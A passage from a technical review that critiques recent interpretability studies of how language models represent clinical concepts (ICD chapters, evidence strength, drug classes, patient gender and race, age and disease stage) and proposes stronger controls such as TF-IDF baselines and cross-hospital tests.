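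The drop from ten features on full notes to two or three on bare diagnoses only weakly supports the first conclusion, because the texts differ in length as well as content. If a feature activates on 6 percent of tokens at random, and counts as active when it appears anywhere in the text, it is almost certain to be active in a note of 1,000 tokens. In a diagnosis of five tokens, it would be active about 27 percent of the time, so on average 2.7 of ten such features would be active, the same as in Qwen3-8B. Repeating the test with ten randomly chosen features that activate on about as many notes would show whether their count falls as steeply. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses random features as a baseline in this way for grammatical categories.

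Even if length had no effect, the drop would not rule out word detectors. A feature that detects the word "furosemide" would activate on most notes about heart failure but not on the words "heart failure". The bare-diagnosis test shows that most of the ten features do not detect the name of the disease, but they may detect the names of drugs, laboratory tests or procedures typical of the specialty.

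The non-clinical sentences are an easy test, because even a feature that detected any medical word would stay inactive on a sentence about football. But they help control for length, since both they and the bare diagnoses are short. In every model, the diagnoses activated more than a hundred times as many features as the sentences did, so the features respond to medical content even when the text is only a few words long.

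The notes from the adjacent chapter are the best control in the experiment because they are full notes of the same kind from the same hospital. If length or general medical vocabulary explained the activations, these notes would activate nearly all ten features, but they activate fewer than one. The result is more impressive because patients usually have several conditions. Huang and colleagues found a hypertension code in 20,046 MIMIC-III hospital stays, about 38 percent of those with a discharge summary. Many patients admitted with lung disease therefore also have circulatory disease in their notes, and a simple detector of circulatory vocabulary should often respond to them.

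But the figures for adjacent chapters are hard to reconcile with the AUCs. If a feature activates on every note in its chapter and on only 6 percent of notes from an adjacent chapter, it activates more strongly on the note from its own chapter in at least 94 percent of comparisons, so its AUC is at least 0.94. Yet the best single feature in Qwen3-8B had an AUC of about 0.88 against the notes of all other chapters. For both results to hold, the feature would have to activate on at least 12 percent of notes from other chapters on average, twice the rate for the adjacent chapter, even though adjacent chapters should be harder to distinguish.

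The figure of 10.0 for full notes may be unreliable. The researchers say that all ten features activate on full notes by construction, because they chose the features for their AUC on such notes. But a high AUC only requires that a feature usually score higher on the chapter's notes than on others, so the feature can still be inactive on many of the chapter's notes. If nobody measured the count on full notes, the table's other figures have no baseline. An average of 0.6 would mean something different if the chapter's notes activated three features instead of ten.

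Adjacent chapters are also not always medically similar. The ICD places skin diseases directly after complications of pregnancy, and few readers would confuse the two kinds of note. The pairs that are easiest to confuse can be far apart in the list. Stroke is in the circulatory chapter, but its symptoms and much of its treatment resemble those of nervous system diseases. Those two chapters are neighbours in the official order, but the misplaced "Sense Organs" entry separates them in the printed list.

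### Carrying over to patients' questions

A direction that depends on a hospital's templates should fail on text without them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the chapter directions from discharge summaries, without any refitting, to texts from a collection of patients' questions, which differ from the summaries in length and voice. They measured how much of each direction's advantage over guessing survived:

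retention = (AUC on new text − 0.5) / (AUC on discharge notes − 0.5)

For Qwen3.5-27B, this is (0.815 − 0.5) / (0.868 − 0.5), or 86 percent.

| Model | AUC on discharge notes | AUC on patient-question texts | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.868 | 0.815 | 86% |
| II-Medical-8B | 0.691 | 0.646 | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.845 | 0.756 | 74% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.823 | 0.709 | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.792 | 0.630 | 45% |

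A weak direction can still have high retention. II-Medical-8B comes second in the table, but its directions rank a text from the right chapter above another text only 65 percent of the time. The absolute AUCs show a clear signal in Qwen3.5-27B and a weak one in the two 8-billion-parameter models.

The researchers shuffled the labels 2,000 times, and no shuffle matched the real result in any model. The directions therefore transfer from discharge notes to patients' questions better than chance, and a ward template cannot explain all of that transfer. Shared vocabulary still could, because patients who ask about heart attacks and doctors who write about them both use the word "heart". A TF-IDF classifier trained on the discharge notes and applied to the same questions would show how well vocabulary alone transfers.

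The new texts may also be closer to hospital notes than the word "questions" suggests, because the appendix describes them as note excerpts from a patient-question corpus. The appendix does not name the corpus or explain who assigned the chapters.

### Evidence strength, a signal that is mostly vocabulary

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, a study by Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh with experiments from June 2026, includes most of the controls that the concept-centre study lacks, but for a different concept. It tests whether models represent how well research supports a medical claim. A claim backed by several large trials should carry more weight than one backed by a single small trial, even if both are true.

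Tayebi Arasteh collected 45,134 claims from six public sources and placed 20,611 of them on a four-level scale (high, moderate, low and very low). USPSTF and CPSTF are American expert panels that make recommendations on preventive care and community health programmes, respectively.

| Source | Claims | Basis of the grade | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of trial reports | 19,870 | Automatic score for risk of bias, split into three bands | 22 |
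| Evidence Inference, outcomes of individual trials | 19,670 | No grade, but many have a true or false label | 15 |
| EBM-NLP, trial abstracts | 4,853 | No grade | 24 |
| Medical reversals, practices that a later trial overturned | 395 | Apparent strength before the reversal | 130 |
| CPSTF | 224 | The panel's finding | 15 |
| USPSTF | 122 | The panel's letter grade | 9 |

The 22 open-weight models had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Twelve were general models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families, six were medical models, and four had been trained to reason step by step. For each model, Tayebi Arasteh trained a logistic probe on the activation at the last token of each claim, chose the best layer on validation claims, and tested the probe on 3,093 other claims. The table compares the main results as medians over the 22 models, except for TF-IDF, which doesn't depend on a model.

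| Classifier and test | AUC |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF on the claim's text | 0.789 |
| Probe | 0.718 |
| Probe within a single source | 0.599 |
| Probe on medical topics left out of training | 0.580 |
| Probe on a grading framework left out of training | 0.520 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.448 |

The words of a claim predicted its grade better than any model's activations did. The probe still beat shuffled labels by a wide margin in every model, so that control alone would have made the result look like a success. The probe also beat, by 11.3 points, a classifier that used the claim's length, its number of hedging words and the rarity of its vocabulary.

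Adding the TF-IDF score to the activations did not help either. The combined classifier scored 5.6 points below TF-IDF alone on average and did not beat it for any model. This is only limited evidence that the activations add nothing, because the classifier could have matched TF-IDF by giving them zero weight. Its lower score suggests overfitting, with thousands of weights per grade fitted to 14,425 training claims. Overfitting may also explain why the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the best probe (0.757), while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave 0.704. Smaller models have shorter vectors, so their probes have fewer weights to overfit. Tayebi Arasteh suggests instead that small models stay closer to surface statistics that a linear probe can read.

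Tayebi Arasteh also sampled up to 20,000 pairs of claims with different grades, grouped them by how similar their words were, and checked how often the probe and TF-IDF each put the better-supported claim first. A word-count classifier gives nearly the same score to two claims with nearly the same words and cannot rank them, so a probe that ranks them correctly must use something else. The probe did worse than TF-IDF in every group that contained pairs, by 8.4 to 8.9 points. However, the collection contains almost no pairs with nearly identical wording, so the group that would have settled the question was empty. In the other groups, TF-IDF still had word differences to use.

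A small part of the signal may be independent of vocabulary. After Tayebi Arasteh removed what TF-IDF could predict, the probe's score still had a rank correlation of 0.114 with the true grade. He reports that this was not significant in any model, but with 3,093 claims a correlation of that size is about six standard errors from zero. Either the test was unusual or a weak signal beyond vocabulary remains.

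#### Transfer to new topics and frameworks

A probe for evidence strength should work on claims from a grading framework it was not trained on. Tayebi Arasteh trained the probe on two of three frameworks (USPSTF, CPSTF and Trialstreamer) and tested it on the third. The median AUC was 0.520, slightly below the 0.531 obtained with shuffled labels. Across medical topics, AUC ranged from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use to 1.000 for cardiovascular disease. The high scores came from topics in which one source supplied most of the claims of a given grade, so the probe could succeed by detecting the source.

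The probe's failure on new frameworks is evidence against it, but the labels also contribute to the failure. Trialstreamer supplies 96 percent of the graded claims, so the probe tested on Trialstreamer learned from only 346 others. The frameworks also measure different things, so even a perfect representation of evidence strength would transfer poorly between their labels. If the CPSTF has strong evidence that a programme does not work, the study grades the claim "high". If the USPSTF recommends against a service, the study grades the claim "very low", although the panel recommends against a service only when it is at least moderately certain that the service brings no net benefit.

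#### What the models answer

When Tayebi Arasteh asked the models directly for the grade, they did no better than guessing, even with eight worked examples (median accuracy 21.8 percent). Their stated grades barely correlated with the true ones. The median rank correlation was −0.034 without examples and 0.075 with them, compared with 0.342 for the probes. The comparison without examples excludes six models because they gave the same grade nearly every time or did not answer in the required format.

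The study compares these accuracies with the 25 percent expected from guessing, but the grades are far from equally common. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 are graded "low", so always answering "low" would be right 48.5 percent of the time. The median probe was right 47.0 percent of the time, and only three of the 22 probes beat 48.5 percent. The rank correlations and AUCs are therefore better evidence of the gap between activations and answers than the accuracies are.

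Tayebi Arasteh also tried to change how much certainty six of the models expressed by adding a direction for evidence strength, fitted by ridge regression on the grades, to the residual stream at the last token of a claim. The effect did not differ significantly from that of random directions of the same size (p = 0.393) and was larger in only three of the six models.

A probe that flags weakly supported claims for review had a median AUC of 0.692, and an ordinary text classifier did about as well. A hospital could therefore flag such claims without using the model's activations.

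#### Separating strength from truth

Well-supported claims are more often true, so a direction for evidence strength could actually be a direction for truth. In the full collection, the strength direction predicted whether a claim was true with an AUC of 0.842. To remove the correlation between strength and truth, Tayebi Arasteh built a smaller set with equal numbers of true and false claims in each grade: 2,000 of each for "low" and 117 of each for "high". The low-grade claims came almost entirely from Evidence Inference. For example, if a trial found that vitamin A raised serum iron, the true claim was that vitamin A raised it and the false claim was that vitamin A lowered it. On this set, the strength direction predicted truth with an AUC of 0.504, which is no better than guessing.

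The study also reports that the directions for strength and truth were at right angles, as two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions usually are. The angle was just as close to 90 degrees (89.3) in the full collection, where the strength direction did predict truth, so it is weak evidence that the model separates the two concepts.

The prediction test is more informative, but the balanced set has a confound. Its low-grade claims come from trial outcomes, while its high-grade claims come from expert panels and the list of overturned practices. A probe identified the grade almost perfectly (0.999) from the style of the source. The result may therefore show that source style, rather than evidence strength, is independent of truth.

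The overturned practices are also poorly labelled. The study labels each one a false claim with strong support, but its printed example is true as written. The example describes the trial that overturned the practice, reports that lockable storage boxes did not reduce pesticide poisoning, and ends by calling the result a reversal. It is also far longer than the claims from other sources. Claims of this kind make up 77 percent of the high grade, so length and the word "reversal" could identify most of that grade.

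The low-grade claims alone avoid the problem of style. In tests on just 34 of these claims, a probe detected truth with a median AUC of 0.585 and did better than chance in 18 of the 22 models. This is slight evidence that the activations contain some information about truth within a single grade.

### What a convincing test would contain

A good test of the circulatory direction would compare it with text-only classifiers, starting with TF-IDF, trained and tested on the same patients. It would report the direction's margin over the strongest of these classifiers and how much that margin varies between splits of the data. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations beat the strongest text-only baseline by only about 2.4 points at predicting whether a model's answer would be correct, which was within the variation between splits. They beat TF-IDF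 by 7.4 points, about four times that variation, at predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. The paper argues that the second gain was to be expected, because refusing is a decision the model itself makes. By the same reasoning, activations may add little to the text when the label is a billing category that someone else assigned.

The researchers should also repeat the test after removing from each note the discharge diagnosis, the names of diseases in the chapter and the drugs usually used to treat them. If TF-IDF fell to near chance while the direction kept most of its AUC, that would be good evidence that the model infers the category from the rest of the note.

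To deal with length, the researchers could cut all notes into passages of equal length or compare notes only within narrow length bands. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) did something similar for position by scoring its probes of reasoning steps separately in each fifth of the text, and the AUC stayed between 0.916 and 0.973. The same study shows why averages over many concepts can mislead. Its activation probes beat the best text-only classifier overall, but the text-only classifier was slightly better on one measure for steps that break a problem into parts, which use stock phrases. A study of disease categories should report this comparison separately for each chapter, since pregnancy probably has a more distinctive vocabulary than infection.

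Comparison notes should be ones a clinician might confuse with the target. Patients with heart failure and patients with pneumonia both arrive short of breath and have chest X-rays, so comparing pneumonia patients with and without heart failure would work here too, provided both groups come from the same wards. Shuffling the diagnoses only among notes from the same ward, as in the position test, would show how much of the AUC comes from recognising the ward.

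The most demanding test would use texts whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B labelled 94.0 percent correctly and a word-count classifier 83.3 percent. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe fell to 60.5 percent and the classifier to 38.6 percent. The probe relied partly on wording, but it also used information that word counts did not supply, and its lead over the classifier roughly doubled on the misleading requests.

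Clinical versions would be easy to write. A sentence that reports a heart attack could be rewritten in three ways: to rule it out, to place it in the patient's family, or to date it to twenty years ago. Clinicians could check that each sentence is realistic, and a difference-of-means direction or a single SAE feature could then be scored on all four. If the circulatory direction gave the same projection for "troponin rose and the ECG showed a heart attack" and "troponin stayed normal and the ECG ruled out a heart attack", it would be detecting vocabulary, however high its AUC on discharge notes.

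The last requirement is to test both the direction and the TF-IDF classifier from the first hospital on notes from a second one, which has its own templates and abbreviations but labels that mean the same thing. Both would probably lose accuracy, and there would be reason to think the direction represents the disease only if it lost clearly less accuracy than the classifier.

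## Are drug classes, patient traits, age and disease stage represented the same way?

An ICD chapter is a yes-or-no category, so it is natural to guess that a model might represent it as one direction. Other clinical concepts are structured differently. Gender has two values in most records, race has several, age is a number, disease stages are ordered, and a drug class groups many drugs. Studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for each of these inside language models and found different patterns, partly because they used different methods.

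### Activation patching

Several of the studies use activation patching, which tests whether a model's output depends on a particular activation. Researchers write two prompts, A and B, that differ in one detail and have different correct answers. They run the model on A and store its activations, then run it on B. They then run B again, but replace the activation at one layer and token with the one stored from A. If the model now gives A's answer, the activation at that layer and token carries information that the answer depends on.

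To score a patch, researchers subtract the model's score for B's answer from its score for A's answer. (The scores are the sums that the model converts into probabilities.) They do this for all three runs and compare the differences, D:

effect = (D_patched − D_B) / (D_A − D_B)

If D is 3 on prompt A, −2 on prompt B and 1.8 after patching, the effect is (1.8 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.76. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored A's answer. If the model responds to both prompts in almost the same way, the denominator is close to zero and the effect becomes meaningless.

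### Drug classes

*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* applies activation patching to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model built on Llama 3. The researchers took drug classes from a list kept by the US National Library of Medicine and wrote pairs of two-option questions. In one pair, the first question asks whether ergotamine or Araldite is a vasoconstrictor, and the second asks which of them is a bronchoconstrictor. Only the class name changes, so the correct answer switches from the first option to the second. The two-option format also avoids the problem that an open question about a drug class could have many correct answers. Llama answered 90 percent of the questions correctly and OpenBioLLM 92 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The wrong options were random compounds, so a rough idea of what each compound does was often enough.

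Overwriting the residual stream at the class name changed the answer in the first ten of the 32 layers. The two prompts differ only in the class name, so overwriting its vectors before the first layer is the same as retyping the name. The effect fades in later layers because later tokens have already taken in the class name through attention. The result therefore shows how long the answer still depends on the vectors at the class name. It doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that early layers play a key role in storing knowledge of drug classes.

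The strongest effects came from the middle tokens of the class name. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work on factual knowledge by Kevin Meng and colleagues had found them at the last token of a name. They suggest that the model may process drug classes through a different mechanism. A simpler explanation is that "vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents" end in the same word. The vector for "agents" is identical in both prompts before the first layer, so copying it there changes nothing. Repeating the test with class names that end in different words would distinguish between the two explanations.

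The researchers also patched the MLPs, the steps that transform each token's vector on its own. Patching a single MLP had little effect, so they patched the MLPs in windows of about ten layers. The average maximum effect was 0.76 for tokens in the class name and 0.80 for the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

#### What the probes show about wording

The same study trained logistic probes to separate adrenergic alpha-agonists, which activate certain receptors, from alpha-antagonists, which block them, and central nervous system stimulants from depressants. For each class, the researchers wrote 300 prompts and kept only the activations at the class name. Probes on single tokens did poorly, while probes on the sum of all the tokens in the name were near perfect at every layer, a flat profile like the one for disease categories. The summed probes were 100 percent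 accurate even on the vectors that enter the first layer. The researchers conclude that knowledge of drug classes is spread across tokens and is present before the model processes them.

However, a token's vector before the first layer depends only on the token. Llama models add information about word order later, inside attention. All 300 prompts for stimulants therefore give the same sum, and all 300 for depressants give another. The probe only has to separate two points, which a linear classifier can always do. It would be just as accurate for "red cars" and "blue cars". The perfect score shows only that the two names contain different tokens, so it isn't evidence that the model represents pharmacology.

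Shared wording can also explain the low accuracy of the single-token probes. "Central nervous system stimulants" and "central nervous system depressants" have three of their four words in common. A classifier given one word at a time is at chance on those three and can be right on the fourth, so its expected accuracy is (3 × 0.5 + 1) / 4, or 62.5 percent. The single-token probes before the first layer scored 62.9 percent in Llama and 63.7 percent in OpenBioLLM. The match is approximate, since the models may split a word into several tokens.

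A better test would train the probe on the drugs' own names, using some stimulants and depressants, and test it on others. If the probe correctly classified a stimulant it was not trained on, the model would have to represent something the drugs share beyond spelling. This study did not run that test, so it does not show whether a drug class has a direction.

### Gender and race

The first version of *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* covered only OLMo-7B-Instruct. The November 2025 version adds instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 32B, for a total of four models, though its abstract counts three. Each model wrote vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients with a given disease. Before any intervention, OLMo-7B made 94 percent of its patients with multiple sclerosis women, compared with about 76 percent in US studies.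 For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the figures were 98 and 64 percent.

To find where the model represents gender, the researchers ran it on "The patient is Male" and stored the MLP output at "Male". While the model processed the request for a vignette, they wrote this vector over the MLP output at one token and layer. They then measured how far the probability of "Male" rose, as a share of the greatest possible rise:

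rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

In OLMo-7B, the best place to intervene was the last token of the disease name at layer 18. When the researchers also doubled the stored vector, all the patients became men. Text quality barely changed, by a standard measure of predictability. In the printed example, Ms. Sarah Johnson becomes Mr. John Smith and still has multiple sclerosis, high blood pressure and diabetes.

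The best layer was layer 5 in Llama, layer 16 in Gemma and layer 39 in OLMo 2 32B. The table shows the share of vignettes with the intended gender or race after patching. The race figures are averages over three target races, and "several layers" means neighbouring layers patched together.

| Trait and model | Disease | One layer | One layer, scaled up | Several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple sclerosis | 23% | 100% | – |
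| Gender, Llama 3.1 8B | Sarcoidosis | 19% | 100% | – |
| Gender, Gemma 2 9B | Multiple sclerosis | 83% | 85% | – |
| Gender, Gemma 2 9B | Sarcoidosis | 92% | 92% | – |
| Gender, OLMo 2 32B | Multiple sclerosis | 96% | 96% | – |
| Race, Llama 3.1 8B | Hepatitis B | 16% | 66% | 96% |
| Race, Gemma 2 9B | Sarcoidosis | 23% | 24% | 91% |
| Race, OLMo 2 32B | Hepatitis B | 26% | 24% | 78% |
| Race, OLMo 2 32B | Sarcoidosis | 6% | 8% | 76% |

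Two further results make it unlikely that overwriting part of a disease name simply damages it and makes the model default to a male patient. Patching the vector from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, into requests about colon cancer raised the share of women from 8 to 96 percent. The vector from "prostate" in "prostate cancer" turned patients into men, just as the one from "Male" did. It also worked outside medicine, changing "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and similar jobs.

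These results fit the idea of a gender direction, because doubling a vector does not change its direction, and two different words had the same effect. But the researchers did not measure the angle between the vectors for "Male" and "prostate", or test whether one direction separates male from female patients across many notes. They did show that the models causally use this information when they write vignettes.

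#### Is race more spread out?

For race, the researchers used two diseases that OLMo-7B associates with particular groups. The model described 74 percent of patients with hepatitis B as Asian and 69 percent of patients with sarcoidosis as Black, compared with about 21 and 38 percent in the United States. Patching one layer usually changed race less than it had changed gender, and patching several layers changed race more. The researchers conclude that race is more dispersed in the model than gender.

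The paper's appendix shows less consistent results for OLMo-7B. The effect of patching hepatitis B prompts depended on the layer, as these averages over the three target races show.

| Patch | Around layer 4 | Around layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 61% | 12% |
| One layer, best scaling | 78% | 38% |
| Five extra layers on each side | 77% | 55% |

At layer 4, doubling one layer's vector worked as well as patching the whole window, so the evidence that race is dispersed comes from the middle layers. The target race also mattered, since an unscaled patch at layer 4 made 98 percent of the patients Hispanic but only 13 percent Caucasian. Patching more layers replaces more of the model's computation, so it should have a larger effect for almost any trait.

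One direction can separate men from women, but four or five racial groups have no natural order, so a single line would have to place some groups between others. A fairer comparison of race and gender would search for a separate direction for each racial group. Two of the researchers later examined how far SAE features can reveal and control a model's reliance on a patient's race, in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025).

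#### Effects on clinical predictions

The researchers then tested whether changing the model's representation of gender or race changes its medical judgements. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, left out any that mentioned depression, and replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with "patient". They patched in "Male" or "Female" at the last token of the prompt, this time in the residual stream, and asked OLMo-7B whether the patient was at risk of depression.

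When patching set the patient's gender or race, the model judged patients to be at risk 3.5 percentage points more often as women than as men, and 8.25 points more often as Black patients than as white ones. These are averages over four wordings of the question, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 5.8 points, so the size of the racial difference depends heavily on the wording. Stating the trait in the prompt instead gave differences of 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race, so the two methods agreed closely on gender, but patching gave about twice the racial difference.

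The researchers also tested how high the model ranked the correct diagnosis in a list of possibilities. The average rank differed by 0.24 places between men and women (p = 0.004) and by 0.08 places between Black and white patients (p = 0.02). Each comparison used 500 lists sampled from a single case, so the p-values are evidence of a difference only for that case, and a different case could give the opposite result.

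### Maps of medical knowledge

In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) looked for representations of age, symptoms, diseases, drugs and drug doses in five open-weight models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, MedGemma 27B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They applied four methods to every layer and marked the layers each method picked out.

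- UMAP, an algorithm that draws high-dimensional points on a flat map, shows whether the activations of similar prompts lie close together.
- Weight saliency measures how strongly each layer's parameters affect the probability of a given answer, using the slope of the loss.
- Layer lesioning removes one layer, and GPT-4o then grades how much worse the model's answer has become.
- Activation patching copies activations between two prompts. For age, one prompt describes a 75-year-old with memory problems, for whom the expected answer is dementia. The other describes a five-year-old, for whom it is epilepsy.

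In Llama, which has 80 layers, the map shows age in layers 0 to 5, symptoms in layers 0 to 9 and 15 to 40, and drugs in layers 15 to 45. Diseases appear in layers 0 to 5 and possibly 27 to 37. Most of these layers are in the first half of the model, but most analyses of Qwen and GPT-OSS pointed to the second half.

Marinescu and colleagues argue that the methods rest on different assumptions, so agreement between them makes a location more credible. However, three of the methods mark the layers that score in the top quarter for that method, so they always mark some layers, even when none is related to the concept. The methods also use different questions for the same concept. For age, saliency uses questions about the age of legal adulthood, and lesioning uses questions about life expectancy around the world. Removing a layer can also damage an answer for reasons unrelated to medicine.

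The patching scores for drug doses are especially unreliable. Scores should lie roughly between 0 and 1, but the best layer in Qwen scored 7.33 with a standard deviation of 12.29. A likely cause is that the model gave nearly the same answer for 5 mg and 100 mg of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, which brings the score's denominator close to zero.

### Age and the break at 18

To study age, Marinescu and colleagues gave the models sentences such as "He is 20 years old", with ages from 1 to 100. On the UMAP plots for Llama, the ages formed a line that bent at many layers and in places changed direction. At layer 37, a gap separated ages 17 and 18 whether the subject was "he", "she" or "someone". The researchers suggest that the model separates minors from adults, and that it may hold other biases about young people.

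Their numerical measure seems to support the opposite conclusion. They fitted a linear formula that predicts age from a point's position on the map, and scored it by R², the share of the variation in age that the formula explains. Averaged over all layers, R² was 0.98 in Llama and GPT-OSS, 0.93 in Qwen, and 0.78 in Gemma and MedGemma. Every model reached at least 0.98 at its best layer.

But R² is a poor test of whether the ages lie on a straight line. Ages evenly spaced along a half circle would still give an R² of 0.99 with the same formula. A full circle would give 0.61, close to the last-layer scores of Gemma (0.63) and Qwen (0.59), although scatter in the points would also lower the score. Llama's high averages are therefore compatible with a curve that bends through 180 degrees.

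If a model represented age along a half circle, a single direction could still rank patients by age. The projection onto the line joining the two ends would rise from the youngest patient to the oldest, but a year in middle age would change it more than a year in infancy or at 95. Adding a fixed multiple of the direction would therefore shift the represented age by different amounts for different patients.

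### What a UMAP plot can distort

UMAP finds each point's nearest neighbours (Marinescu and colleagues used 15) and arranges the points on a map so that neighbours stay together. It does little to preserve long distances, so the gap between two clusters, the size of a cluster and the curve of a long line can all be products of the layout. UMAP can also widen a small gap between neighbouring ages. If slightly more of age 18's nearest neighbours are older than younger, it may place the ages on either side of 18 far apart.

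In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) measured how much UMAP distorts distances between language-model activations. They reduced the activations to 50 dimensions and compared the distances between 20,000 pairs of points before and after. The normalised error was 10 to 12 in early layers and 3 to 4 in later ones, where 0 would mean that every distance was unchanged. Part of this error arises because UMAP doesn't preserve the original scale, but a two-dimensional plot has even less room to preserve distances than a 50-dimensional map.

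At some middle layers, the activations of Gemma and MedGemma collapsed into three or four blobs on the map, then spread out again in later layers. Marinescu and colleagues suspect that the models waste capacity in those middle layers, and propose changing how they are trained. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues, whose study included both models, found that SAE features separated disease categories at every depth they could test, with no drop in the middle. The collapse may therefore come from a few very large values that dominate the distances between activations, while the medical information remains readable in the rest.

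A researcher could test the break at 18 without a map by measuring the distances between the original activations for 16 and 17, 17 and 18, and 18 and 19. If the distance between 17 and 18 is much larger than the other two, the break is real. Repeating the test with the ages written as words would show whether the break depends on the digits.

### Disease stage

To study disease stage, Marinescu and colleagues wrote nine sentences for each of four diseases: Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, COVID-19 and the lung disease COPD. Each series runs from "Someone is healthy with no symptoms" to the person's death. On the maps for Llama, the stages curved back, so late stages lay near the healthy one.

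The researchers tested whether disease stages were represented in order by finding the stage closest to stage 1, excluding stage 2. An ordered sequence would give stage 3. Averaged over diseases and layers, the result was about stage 7 in Llama and ranged from 5.7 to 7.2 across the five models. Similarly, the stage closest to death, excluding stage 8, should be stage 7, but the average in Llama was 5.1. The researchers compare this pattern with the circles that other work has found for days of the week.

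The wording of the sentences may explain part of it. In the series for Parkinson's disease, stages 2 to 6 begin with "Someone has" or "Someone experiences". Stage 7, "Someone is unable to walk without assistance", is the first after stage 1 to begin with "Someone is", and it was also the closest to stage 1 at most layers. The layer scores also fit this explanation, because the lowest average in Llama, 6.25, came from layer 0, where the vectors still mostly reflect the words.

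Wording explains the Alzheimer's series less easily. Stages 2 to 4, which describe mild forgetfulness, were often the closest to the sentence "Someone just died from severe cognitive decline". Stage 7 was further away, even though it shares the phrase "severe cognitive decline" with that sentence.

With one sentence per stage, the study can't separate the effect of a stage from the effect of its wording. Using twenty sentences per stage, with the same openings for all stages, would average out most of the effect of wording. The researchers also suggest training models to place each stage further from the healthy state than the one before. That would be premature until someone shows that the curve persists when the sentences are reworded and that it harms the models' answers.

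### Drugs by specialty or by mechanism

The same maps give another view of drug classes. Marinescu and colleagues used sentences such as "A patient takes Atorvastatin" and grouped the drugs in two ways: by mechanism of action, meaning how the drug works in the body, and by the medical specialty that uses it. They scored each grouping with the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a drug's average distance to the other drugs in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 4 and b is 5, the score is 0.2. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score below 0 means the drug is closer to another group than to its own. The researchers computed the scores from a 30-dimensional UMAP projection to keep more information.

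At its best layer, Llama scored 0.19 for specialty and 0.07 for mechanism. The other four models scored 0.01 to 0.07 for specialty and −0.01 to 0.07 for mechanism. Marinescu and colleagues also tested six medical models, and all of them scored higher for specialty (0.13 to 0.26) than for mechanism (0.05 to 0.14).

The order is consistent, but the groups overlap heavily even at a score of 0.26, and the scores in the four other general models are barely distinguishable from zero. The comparison may also favour specialty. If there are more mechanisms than specialties, each mechanism is compared with more groups, and the nearest is likely to be closer. Scoring random groupings of the same sizes would show how much of the difference comes from this.

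Grouping drugs by specialty also matches the training text more closely than grouping them by mechanism. Texts about heart patients mention statins, beta blockers and blood thinners together, although these drugs work in different ways. A model that learns from which words occur together would place them near one another. It could still have a direction for mechanism, because a silhouette score measures overall distance and one direction may contribute little to that distance. A linear probe tested on held-out drugs could find such a direction even if the map showed no groups.

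### When one direction is the wrong description

A single direction can be inadequate when a concept is represented as a curve, a region or a tree. For example, suppose a disease has six stages evenly spaced around a circle, 60 degrees apart. The projections on a direction that points at stage 1 are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. Stage 2 (mild illness) and stage 6 (death) have the same projection, so a monitor that uses this direction can't tell them apart. Turning the direction slightly towards stage 2 gives every stage its own value, but the values still fall up to stage 4 and then rise, so death scores between stages 2 and 3. No single direction puts all six stages in order. The stage is still linearly readable using two directions at right angles, because the two projections together give its position on the circle.

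A concept can also occupy a region of activation space that doesn't correspond to a simple direction. To allow for this, Specht and colleagues reduce the activations with UMAP, use a clustering algorithm to find dense groups of tokens, and treat each group as a concept whatever its shape. Across nine models from the GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Tulu families, a median of 45 percent of tokens fell into a group. A language model labelled 53 percent of the groups in Qwen3-8B as syntactic (about grammar or word form) and 40 percent as semantic (about meaning).

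This method assumes that concepts can be curved but doesn't test whether any given concept is. It also depends on UMAP, which introduces distortions. The study tested no medical concepts, so it doesn't show that a clinical direction is wrong. Its comparison between models is more useful, because the groups matched well between Qwen models of different sizes but only weakly between model families. A clinical concept that has a simple shape in Qwen may therefore have a different one in Llama.

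The ICD groups diagnoses into categories and categories into chapters, so the closest comparison is with other hierarchies. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For example, Osaka is part of Japan, which is part of Eastern Asia. They tested two Llama and two Qwen3 models, using only facts that the models answered correctly.

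For each level of each tree, they fitted a linear map from the representation of a child, s, to that of its parent:

R(s) = W s + b

Running the map backwards from a parent gives a concept vector that represents what the parent's children should look like. To classify a new child, the researchers choose the parent whose vector has the largest product with the child's activation. To test the maps on unseen parts of the tree, they trained them on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on places in Asia and Africa.

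| Domain, Llama 3.1 8B | Average of the children | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 41% | 68% |
| Research topics | 29% | 52% |
| People | 47% | 89% |
| Organisations | 35% | 93% |
| Organisms | 44% | 72% |

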